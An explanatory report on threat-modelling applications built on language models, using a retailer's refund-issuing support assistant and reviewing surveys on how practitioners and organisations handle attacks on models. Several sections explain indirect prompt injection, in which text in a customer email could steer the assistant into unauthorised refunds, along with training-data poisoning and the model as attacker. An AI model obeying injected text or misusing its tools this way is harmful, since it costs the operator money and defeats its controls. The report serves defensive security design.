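# Treating AI models as components in security work: inventories, threat models and reusable threat patterns

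## What makes an AI model a security-relevant component?

Companies now build large language models, programs that take in and produce text, into customer support, search, programming tools and much other everyday software. In these products, the model sits alongside databases, user accounts and payment systems, and someone who can steer its output may be able to reach them through it. Security engineers have long examined software part by part. Treating a model as a component means examining it the same way, along with everything that exists because of it, such as its instructions, the documents it draws on and the functions it can call.

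### The vocabulary of a design review

The terms "component" and "asset" are older than language models and need little change to cover them. *System Component*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a component as an identifiable piece of information technology that serves as a building block of a system. US defence contracting rules, as reproduced by the IT firm Agile IT, define an asset as anything of value to an organisation, including people and networks as well as software. A model is a component, and it either is an asset or gives access to assets. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security consultancy NCC Group, lists what an attacker might want from a model: secrets in its training data or prompt, its structure, the services it can call, and the computing power it runs on.

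A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the edge between the public internet and a private network. Calls across a trust boundary often require checking who the caller is and what that caller may do, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted until it has validated them.

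A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system and what its builders will do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, organises the exercise around four questions. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers this to "What are we building?", which people sometimes use, because "building" suggests that the team must review the whole product, including finished parts, whenever it adds a feature. The second, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately broad so that someone who has never seen a list of attack types can answer it. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", allows the team to accept a risk, pass it to someone else or drop the feature, as well as to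 fix the fault. The fourth is "Did we do a good job?", which the Manifesto softens to "good enough" for organisations that are just starting.

Teams often answer the opening question with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that move between them. Shostack (2026) argues in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to systems that call language models, that these diagrams can include a language model without new notation. But the team has to know which parts to draw.

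### Inside a model-based application

A retailer might have a support assistant that reads customers' emails, retrieves help articles, looks up orders and can issue refunds of up to €100. It handles 2 million messages a month. The retailer pays a supplier for network access to the model through an API (a programming interface), and neither trained the model nor runs it. A diagram might show the assistant as a single box labelled "AI", but a reviewer can break it down as follows.

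| Part | What it is | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that turns input text into output text, on a supplier's machines or the team's own | Hosted by the supplier |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions, which go out with every request | Tone, refund policy, cases for a human |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the application looks up and adds to the input | Help articles |
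| Memory | Material from earlier sessions that the application adds to later ones | None at first; saved notes on a customer would be memory |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call | Order lookup, refunds |
| Output handling | Code that checks the model's output and passes it on | Sends replies, forwards refund requests |
| Serving software | Programs that load the model, accept requests and keep logs | Mostly the supplier's; the retailer has a client library, an access key and its own logs |

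Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The retailer's code fetches the email and searches the help articles for passages on damaged goods. It joins the system prompt, a description of each tool, the passages and the email into one text, which it sends to the model's supplier. The model returns a short piece of structured text that names the order lookup and gives an order number. The retailer's code runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends it all again. This time the output names the refund function and an amount, say €35. The code calls the payment system, adds the confirmation and sends the text a third time. The model then returns an email to the customer, which the output handling checks and sends.

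So one complaint about a kettle has crossed the boundary between retailer and supplier three times in each direction, each time with the customer's own words included. The retailer's code, not the model, accessed the order database and the payment system using the retailer's credentials, so any check on the refund has to be in that code.

The drawing therefore needs a trust boundary that an ordinary web application lacks, between the model's output and the code that acts on it. The NCC Group analysis goes further and treats the model itself as a possible attacker. Much of the traffic is also hidden from the customer. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security firm Invicti's summary of recent industry guidance, counts tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as hidden context along with the system prompt, and repeats the advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

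### Instructions and data in one stream

Untrusted text is an old security problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written application passes it to the database, which executes it. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

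Language models have no equivalent because of how they take their input. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) writes a model's response as f(p), where f is the model and p is the prompt, an instruction joined end to end with the data to be worked on. Because p is the function's only argument, nothing outside it marks where the instruction ends and the data begins. In a fuller application, according to the software vendor Respan (2026), the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and the conversation so far all arrive in one stream of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process.

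Developers can mark boundaries within the text with delimiters or speaker labels, and train models to give more weight to some labels than to others. These measures help, but the marks are themselves part of the input, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point about detection and training in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He argues that these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that only predicts the next token, and that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Shostack's 2026 paper calls the problem currently unsolvable. The survey gives slightly more reason for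 hope, listing research on input regions that a model could read but not execute, and on separate policy software that would decide which content may authorise an action.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its developer's instructions. It is direct when a person types it into a conversation with the model, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads during a task, such as a web page, document or email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described indirect injection at a time when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper demonstrated it against Bing's chat, then running on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. An attacker only had to place text where the application was likely to retrieve it, and needed no access to the application itself.

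Definitions of prompt injection differ slightly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports industry guidance, summarised by Invicti, that includes any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if a legitimate user sent it with no bad purpose. David C places the fault in the application, where developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as though a boundary between the two had held. His definition is more useful for a design review because a reviewer can look for that mistake in a diagram before any attack.

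Finding untrusted text in a model's input means asking who wrote each piece. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) makes the usual distinction. It treats the prompt as trusted because the system's designer wrote it, and retrieved documents, tool results and web pages as untrusted because they come from outside. The support assistant's inputs are harder to classify. Its help articles are only as trustworthy as the people who can edit them. An order record comes from the retailer's own database but may contain a delivery note that the customer typed. The email is the hardest case because it is both a request the assistant should act on and text from a stranger. An injection in the email counts as indirect because the developer's prompt sets the task and the email is the material for it.

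### Who runs the model

How much of this a team can inspect depends on where the model comes from. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between teams that train their own model, teams that operate a model someone else trained, and teams that call one through an API.

A team that trains its own model can see and change the training data, the training process and the finished parameters (the numbers set during training). It is also responsible for all of them, including anything an outsider has slipped into the data.

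A team that operates someone else's model usually downloads its parameters from a public repository and runs them on rented or owned machines. Because the team holds the file, it can keep the same version indefinitely, log every request and disconnect the machine from the internet. But it had no say in the training and often cannot see the training data. If customers use the model, the team has to put its own safety tools in place, according to the blog.

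A team that calls a model by API sees what it sends and what comes back. Suppliers generally want to keep a model's architecture and parameters confidential, as NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the caller has to rely on what the supplier says about much else. The main concern raised in the blog here is the information that each call discloses. All 2 million of the retailer's monthly messages leave its systems at least once, many of them presumably with names, addresses and order histories.

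Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* paper groups operated and called models together because the team cannot alter the training of either. The team can still consider what it knows of the training when it chooses a model, and it can test the model for the biases that matter to its use. In all three arrangements, the system prompt, retrieval, tools and output handling are normally the team's own work. The retailer has the least possible access to its model, but it can still examine nearly everything else listed in the table above.

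### Two meanings of "black box"

People call AI models black boxes, and they may mean either of two things.

One property that makes an AI model security-relevant is that nobody can read its internals. Attack research classifies settings by the attacker's access. NIST calls a setting white-box when the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, and black-box when the attacker can only send queries. A retailer that calls a model through an API has only black-box access too, even though it is the defender. Having the parameters would be of limited help, because the team can't tell from a very long list of numbers why a particular customer got a refund. Shostack warns that a model that has to justify its earlier output will produce something plausible rather than an accurate analysis of what happened. Because outputs vary from run to run, the team may also find it hard to reproduce the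 case.

The other meaning is that nobody has examined what surrounds the model. Is the €100 limit enforced in the refund code, or only stated in the system prompt? Which account does the order lookup use, and could that account also change an order? Who can edit a help article? Where do the logs go, and how long does the supplier keep its copy? The retailer can answer these questions from its code, settings and contracts, without any insight into a neural network. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and people then accept a true remark about the model ("we can't see inside it") as an answer about the refund function.

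### Component or actor

*OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, which Invicti and Infosecurity Magazine describe, distinguishes a model as a component from a model as an actor. It comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, and covers the model as a component inside an application. Once the model has tools it can call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems, a second list applies, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications of December 2025. Steve Wilson, who founded the older list, links this distinction to a move from models that generate content to agents that act on their own, and calls for enforceable controls on what such systems can access, decide and do (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

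OWASP's definition of "component" is narrower than NIST's. OWASP treats an agent that issues refunds as an actor, but the agent is still a building block of the retailer's system and belongs on the same diagram as everything else. OWASP has separate lists for components and actors, but the line between them is blurry. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, is on the component list although it is largely about tools. Respan says many real incidents fall on the line, and OWASP itself advises reading both lists.

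In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security vendor Mend.io offers a more practical test for a team assessing a particular system. The team checks whether the AI component can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps state between sessions, what it can write to, and what lies downstream of that. The support assistant calls two tools and keeps no state until the retailer adds customer notes. Its ability to write to the payment system and to customers' inboxes is enough to make it an actor.

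An earlier version that only drafted replies for staff to send would have been a component in OWASP's sense, but the version with the refund tool could lose more money through its mistakes. As an illustration, if one message in 10,000 led to a mistaken output, whether through an attack or an ordinary error, 2 million messages a month would produce 200 mistakes. In the drafting version, these would be 200 bad drafts, most of which staff would presumably catch. In the version with the refund tool, they could be 200 refunds at the full €100, or €20,000 a month. The limit would not prevent this because it caps the size of each refund but not the number.

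## Why do practitioners treat models as black boxes?

Most research on what machine-learning practitioners know about attacks dates from 2020 to 2023, and its participants mainly worked with models that they or their colleagues had trained or adapted. That makes it a poor guide to how many developers understand prompt injection today. The reasons participants gave for not worrying about attacks are more useful, because many of them would still sound natural in a design review.

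### Interest without training

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners, most of them in Europe, between July and October 2020. The online questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks: poisoning (tampering with training data), evasion (altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong), inversion (reconstructing training data from a model) and impersonation (making an attacker's input pass for someone else's). Of the respondents, 24% had heard of none of the four. Although 65% called the security of their models important or very important, they knew hardly more about attacks and defences than the rest (the correlation was 0.07).

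Only 30% had learned about the subject at university. Most had learned about it through practice or self-study, and people with higher degrees were no better informed. Awareness was most strongly associated with years of work with machine learning, but the correlation was moderate (0.36).

The paper's finding that awareness was "relatively low" needs some care. Boenisch and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.39, but 0 and 1 represent only the least and most aware people in the sample, so the median doesn't measure how much people knew in absolute terms. The 24% and the fact that more than half had heard of each attack are easier to interpret. The sample was also self-selected. The survey announced its subject, and of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, including 11 students whom the researchers later removed. If anything, such a group would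 know more than average.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper, but its evidence is not much newer. It reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures of background), while a background in machine learning showed no significant link to concern (0.101 and 0.056). This is a hint at most, because the researchers made six such comparisons. A standard correction for that would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result meets.

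In the academic half of the paper, 15 Carnegie Mellon University students tried two short hacking exercises, one of which was to poison a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But the students were security enthusiasts who had volunteered, and they answered different questions from the professionals, so the two groups are only loosely comparable.

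Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, also describes awareness as low, but this literature review relies partly on Boenisch and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also finds that existing standards for documenting models and datasets leave out security, which makes it harder for practitioners to learn about security on the job. Similarly, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, report that researchers have catalogued and measured many risks, but practitioners get little guidance on which ones apply to a particular use.

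### Attacks on the model and attacks around it

Interviews show more clearly what people misunderstand. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. (Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models and their training data, and of defences against them.) The interviewers asked each person to draw a machine-learning project on a shared whiteboard and say where it might be attacked, then described specific attacks for discussion. Nine of the 14 participants who reported their education had doctorates, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning.

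Even so, many of them went from discussing attacks on the model to discussing ordinary break-ins. One was reasoning about evasion but began to talk about the access keys for the deployed system. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library, though in machine learning it can mean a trigger hidden in a model during training. A third said that to poison the company's model, "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure".

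The last of these is probably the most harmful mistake. Poisoned data can arrive as an ordinary upload, and the cloud's access controls would let it in because the user is allowed to upload. The retailer could make the same error with its support assistant. A login and encryption protect the mail server, but they don't stop an email containing a prompt injection, because it arrives through the normal delivery process.

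The practitioners were ahead of the researchers, though, in looking beyond the individual model. Academic work at the time mostly examined single models in isolation. Eleven of the 15 interviewees described their project as a sequence of steps, six mentioned several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within one, and five included the larger product. These descriptions are close to how a data flow diagram represents a system. The malicious Python library is a real threat to such a system too, even if it wasn't the one the interviewers had in mind. However, some people who took this broader view struggled to name a specific threat, including one who said that threats were "like everywhere".

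Fifteen interviews can show that a misunderstanding exists, but not how common it is. The sample also lacks large firms, because the two multinationals the researchers approached declined to take part after internal risk assessments.

### Somebody else's job

Four of the 15 interviewees thought that someone else, such as a client or another team, was responsible for dealing with threats to models. Some of the people whom Boenisch and colleagues surveyed similarly relied on their cloud supplier. When asked how European data protection law had changed their work, one replied that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Another hoped that the default security of such services was "enough to protect my models and data". At some companies in the survey, both small and large, nobody was responsible for the security of models.

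The evidence comes from only four interviewees and a handful of written comments. The assumption is understandable, since the supplier is responsible for the hosted model, but it is wrong about the refund code, which the supplier has never seen.

### Few attacks to point to

Practitioners also dismissed attacks on models because they had not seen any. One, whose company let users upload images, said poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company had not seen much of it. Seven of the 15 interviewees doubted that attackers would have the motive or the ability.

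For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners. Only 17.2% thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said that someone had already circumvented one of their AI systems.

The researchers could classify only five of the 24 reported cases as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Six others were data breaches, four were ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine had descriptions that were missing or too vague to classify. Two of the three evasion cases were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the most detailed case, workers who labeled training data felt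 threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Respondents who had seen a circumvention, or expected one, reported more defences. Incidents may prompt people to act, although a single survey can't establish which came first. Respondents who said they already knew about adversarial machine learning also rated individual attacks as more relevant. Kakkad and colleagues found a similar pattern for participants with security backgrounds, in a sample less than a tenth the size.

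The ratings seem somewhat informative. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack that makes no technical sense, and respondents rated it less relevant than the real ones, though a few were highly concerned about it. Low numbers of reported attacks are harder to interpret because teams that don't monitor their models for attacks are unlikely to notice any. Some people also declined the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to their field.

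### Decisions made by the supplier

Even a well-trained team with a clear mandate can't interpret a model's parameters. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group co-founded by the software security specialist Gary McGraw, argues that this opacity is itself a risk. Its January 2024 analysis of large language models identifies 81 risks. In the abstract of a talk on the analysis, McGraw associates 23 of them (28%) with the black box. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) puts the share at "more than a quarter".

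In 2020, BIML published a general model of machine learning with nine components. When the group adapted it to large language models, four of the nine were hidden inside the supplier's black box, McGraw explains in Decipher's *Q&A*. The supplier had already chosen the training data, decided how to divide it and determined when the model was finished. Anyone who buys or rents the model accepts the risks of those decisions, usually without knowing what they were. The data come largely from internet scrapes that are too big for anyone to check, so they include errors and sometimes poisoned data. Training the model a little further on a company's own material doesn't remove these risks, McGraw says in TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*.

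Buyers of closed software have always depended on decisions they can't see, and the retailer doesn't know how its payment provider wrote its code either. But McGraw describes a language model as an unpredictable kind of API, which can return different answers to exactly the same text. If that's right, the retailer learns less from testing the model than it would from testing the payment service, so the missing documentation matters more.

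McGraw wants regulators to make suppliers disclose what went into a model, much as food companies list ingredients. In an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, a computing association, he says that labelling the data's sources would give users some idea of what the model had become, but would not explain how it works. Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. In a 2022 study that Appel cites, Liang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the models they examined had a model card, the standard short description that developers publish with a model. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

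The figure of 23 reflects how BIML's analysts sorted their own list of risks, and other analysts might have sorted it differently. It does not measure how often these risks cause harm. In its summary of the analysis, BIML says that securing even an application that merely uses a language model requires a close look at that particular system's design, so it does not treat opacity as a reason to stop looking.

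### The case for low concern

Practitioners who worried little about attacks on their models may have been right. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the AI security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading that attackers had much easier ways to get what they wanted, such as finding a company's machine-learning engineers on LinkedIn and using a false identity to deceive them.

The best evidence for this view is a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), in which 271 practitioners reported between April and July 2023 what outsiders could access. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases and no access to the model itself in 75.5%. They could query the model in 39.5% of cases and could not in 48.1%. A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access at all, not even to the model's outputs.

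Researchers had generally assumed conditions far more favorable to the attacker. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers the survey used for comparison, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. Most papers on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it repeatedly, needed 100 to 100,000 queries, whereas companies tended to allow none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Evasion attacks that require the model's parameters would have been possible against only 4.1% of the respondents' models. So someone in the 2022 survey who dismissed poisoning because "no one can access the training samples" may well have been describing their system accurately.

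Each of the six attacks that Grosse and colleagues considered was feasible against some respondents' systems, so the researchers did not conclude that practitioners could ignore the research. At least 42% of those who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it. And 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which means training them further on their own data. These respondents had therefore inherited the kind of decisions that worry BIML, however well they guarded their own systems.

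### When the model reads email and issues refunds

The 2023 survey left out many of the people for whom this question now matters most. Grosse and colleagues wanted respondents who worked directly with models or data, so they did not send the questionnaire to people who said they only worked with tools such as ChatGPT. The team behind the retailer's assistant calls a hosted model and trains nothing, so it might not have received the questionnaire. None of the other surveys aimed to sample such teams either. Prompt injection was also not one of the six attacks.

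The survey also measured exposure by whether outsiders could query the model, which indirect injection doesn't require. An internal assistant that summarises incoming email for staff would count as closed because outsiders can't query it, yet anyone who knows the company's email address can put text into its input. Capping queries also helps less against this attack, since a single email may be enough.

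The reasons that Grosse and colleagues recorded in 2022 for dismissing poisoning and evasion can be checked against the support assistant one by one.

| Reason for dismissing the attack | Mentions in 2022 | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 14 for poisoning, 11 for evasion | Any customer can write an email that the model will read |
| The attack is not relevant to this use | 9 for poisoning, 10 for evasion | The model can look up orders and request refunds, so steering it is useful |
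| No attacker would bother | 8 for poisoning, 7 for evasion | Each refund is worth up to €100 |
| A person checks the data | 5 for poisoning | Nobody reads 2 million messages a month before the model does |

All four reasons fail to protect the refund function because of what the retailer has connected to the model. The surveys mostly cover attacks that steal from a model or fool it, and they omit the case nccdavid raises, in which the model itself acts as the attacker.

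Practitioners can still reasonably worry little about some attacks and some systems. The retailer has no training data of its own to poison, and if someone copied the hosted model, the supplier would bear most of the loss. An outsider would have very few ways to attack an assistant that only read articles written by staff and only drafted text for a person to check.

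## What in an organisation keeps ordinary security practice away from models?

An engineer may understand that a customer's email can change what the support assistant does and still be unable to do anything about it. A security review needs an owner, staff time and someone who can delay a release until the team has fixed the problems found. Interviews and surveys since 2020 suggest that many organisations lack some or all of these for reviewing models, and some of the causes are much older than language models.

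### Divided ownership

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reported interviews with 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. The researchers, all from Microsoft, spoke at each one to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Every organisation called the security of its AI systems important to the business. Only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its findings.)

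Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, perhaps because these analysts were used to large companies testing the software they publish. Some organisations that rented models expected the provider to supply robust ones. The sample excluded start-ups and leaned towards fields such as health care and cybersecurity, so if anything its organisations should have been more concerned about security than most.

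Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated the reasons for this kind of neglect in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork. The advertisement didn't mention security, so it was less likely to attract people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

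Several participants worked in isolation from the people they needed to work with. Data scientists didn't know how colleagues had gathered the data, and a data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. One manager in banking had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two lived in "two different sets of worlds". This separation matters especially for poisoning, because the attacker tampers with data that one team collects and the harm occurs in a model that another team has deployed. When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants named security programmers, web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company, and only one participant had a dedicated team for it.

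The retailer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the product team writes the system prompt, support staff edit the help articles, the payments team owns the refund function and the supplier runs the model. An instruction injected in an email would pass through several groups' parts before triggering a refund, and each group could truthfully report that its part worked as designed.

Giving everything to one person also has drawbacks. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) reports that data scientists in the semiconductor industry often run the whole pipeline because their teams have no data engineers or machine-learning engineers. They can see the full path of the data but presumably have little time left to think about attacks on it.

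More recent interviews suggest that people still pass responsibility to others. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes departments that wanted another department to handle AI compliance, especially the paperwork, and participants who were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) finds that developers often leave security to the model itself, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. In the support assistant, leaving security to the model would mean a line in the system prompt about ignoring suspicious requests and no check in the refund code.

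### Too few people and too little time

Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted to protect their models but couldn't see how to find the time or money. One said that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals". Another, who worked in defence intelligence, thought an adequate defence would take three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences also make a model less accurate, and one analyst said that accuracy mattered so much to a bank that the security staff, not the modellers, would have to adapt. A team that uses a hosted model faces a similar conflict when deciding whether a person should approve refunds, because approval makes customers wait longer.

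Research on threat modelling in general shows that much of this has nothing to do with AI. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists at seven organisations with thousands of employees each, between August 2022 and February 2023. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the work and supplied the first contacts, who all worked at organisations in critical sectors. The seven organisations are probably among the better prepared in the country.

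Even so, their security teams could not help every development team that might have wanted it. Several had a backlog of high-risk applications that were already in use, the stage at which design flaws are hardest to correct. Architectural documents were usually out of date, so threat modelling sessions often began with people redrawing the system. Whether anyone acted on a threat model depended largely on the team and its product owner, and one product owner didn't find the subject "exciting enough right now". Teams seldom revisited a threat model once it was finished.

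*Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani, 2021) found the same neglect of updates in interviews with 11 experts on systems in which software controls machinery, such as vehicles and industrial plants. One expert did not review threat models even after the systems had changed. Another, who analysed systems for other businesses, saw no need for a process to revise the threat models.

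An organisation with these habits is unlikely to make an exception for its models. Outdated threat models may also do more harm when a system includes an AI model, because small changes can matter so much. The retailer needs only a little code to give its assistant a new tool or a memory of past conversations, and the supplier may replace the model behind the API. A diagram from the month before would then omit the part most useful to an attacker.

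### Releases without a review

Threat modelling was rarely compulsory at the Dutch organisations, although some required it for their most sensitive applications. Many of the specialists preferred to keep it voluntary because they thought teams required to do it would lose interest and do it only to comply. One worried that people would stop writing problems down.

The interviews by Mink and colleagues give some reason to doubt that voluntary reviews are enough. Machine learning produces more new material than anyone can follow, so participants mostly learned what a project, employer or degree required. Hardly any of these requirements covered attacks on models. Only one participant had deliberately tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks, and none monitored a deployed model for them. The other participants ran many checks, but for accuracy, unusual inputs or the security of the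 surrounding infrastructure.

Reviews have become more common since, although the measured increase depends on who is surveyed. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Forty per cent reviewed their tools periodically before deployment and 24% only once, which leaves about a third with no process. The 804 respondents were executives, academics and leaders from civil society and public-sector cybersecurity, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, so they are hardly typical of businesses in general.

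The British government's annual survey better reflects ordinary companies. Fieldwork for DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) ran from August to December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary on the business advice site nibusinessinfo, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of these had security measures for its risks. Businesses that were only considering AI may have had nothing to protect yet, so the 24% figure probably somewhat overstates the gap.

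Other results from the same survey suggest a wider weakness. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* reports that only about 30% of businesses and charities had carried out risk assessments. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that 31% of businesses had board-level responsibility for cyber security, up from 27%. Most British businesses that have not reviewed their AI would probably not have reviewed an ordinary application either.

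### Buying a model like other software

Ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study relied on machine learning as a service. A company that rents a model usually has a purchasing process that could include a security review. But that review works only if the supplier answers questions, and the Dutch specialists found that suppliers varied greatly in the security documentation they could provide. Fixing a problem on an external host could also involve a ticket, long email exchanges and phone calls.

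Ordinary software contracts tend to cover availability, support and the handling of personal data. The retailer would also want to know whether the supplier will give notice before changing the model, how long it keeps messages, whether it may train on them and how the model performed in prompt injection tests. Suppliers already disclose little about how they built their models, and a mid-sized retailer may not be an important enough customer to change that.

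A purchasing review can also miss later changes, because it happens when the company signs the contract. If the retailer first bought access to a model that drafted replies for staff, the reviewers would reasonably have asked about customer data and approved the purchase. The retailer's developers could then have added the refund tool in their own code, without a new purchase to prompt a second review.

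Some of the Dutch organisations had threat-modelled systems during tendering, before they chose a supplier, and this gave them concrete security requirements. Participants credited one such exercise with later preventing a ransomware attack. That is a single account from people who favour the method, but a buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing a contract.

### Staff who do not wait for approval

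Shadow AI is the use of AI systems that an organisation has not approved. Because it involves no project or purchase, nothing prompts the usual review. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) collects several surveys of how common it is. In a 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which have a commercial interest in AI at work, 78% of those who used AI brought their own tools. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

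The same paper cites IBM, which sells security products, as finding that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Only 37% had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per breach. Shadow AI may not have caused the extra cost, since a company with weak controls might have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches.

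Banning generative AI doesn't reliably stop employees from using it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, including eight whose employers had prohibited generative AI. Some of those eight used it secretly. They were reluctant to give up tools that made them more productive, especially given their disability, and one described needing help to keep up with chat messages during meetings. A participant with some responsibility for other employees had overlooked such use several times because it seemed to improve the work.

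At the retailer, a support agent might paste a complaint into a free chatbot to get a politer reply. Customer data would leave the company, but the chatbot couldn't issue a refund. An employee who connected a personal AI account to the shared support inbox would create a larger problem, because the company would then have a second assistant that nobody had reviewed. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), on risks to critical infrastructure, lists customer communication, code review and support for operational decisions among the reported uses of unapproved AI, and reports that these applications often remain in place for long periods. Finding them is partly a technical task, but a company also has to offer staff a tool they would rather use.

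### Security teams as users

Security staff face these pressures too. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The interviewees worked in security operations centres, which monitor networks and respond to attacks. Nineteen were in the EU and six in the United States, and all had used language models. The interviews concern security teams' own use of models, so they are only indirect evidence about how companies secure AI products.

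Each participant brainstormed uses for language models and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew a flowchart of an ideal workflow that included a model and argued against their own design. Finally, the researchers gave them five risks to rate: hallucination, bias, model drift (performance that worsens as conditions change), over-reliance and data leakage. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may miss a real attack.

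The researchers had left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list because these are methods of attack rather than consequences of using a model, but many participants brought them up anyway. One had found a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that exposed the salaries of all employees. So ignorance of the attacks can't be the main obstacle for this group, though people who volunteer for a study of language models may know more about such attacks than their colleagues do.

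The technical obstacles participants described were unreliable or generic output, security products that didn't work together, a lack of data for fine-tuning, and decisions nobody could explain. One model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the company's routine. Many participants blamed such failures more on their own organisation's poor data and disconnected systems than on the model.

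Participants described intense competitive pressure to adopt models, misconceptions about what models can do and uncertainty about who controlled their use. One chief information security officer asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. Participants were also confused about the law. One European participant believed that no regulations applied, while another considered them "showstoppers", especially for automation. The Americans were much less worried about legal limits.

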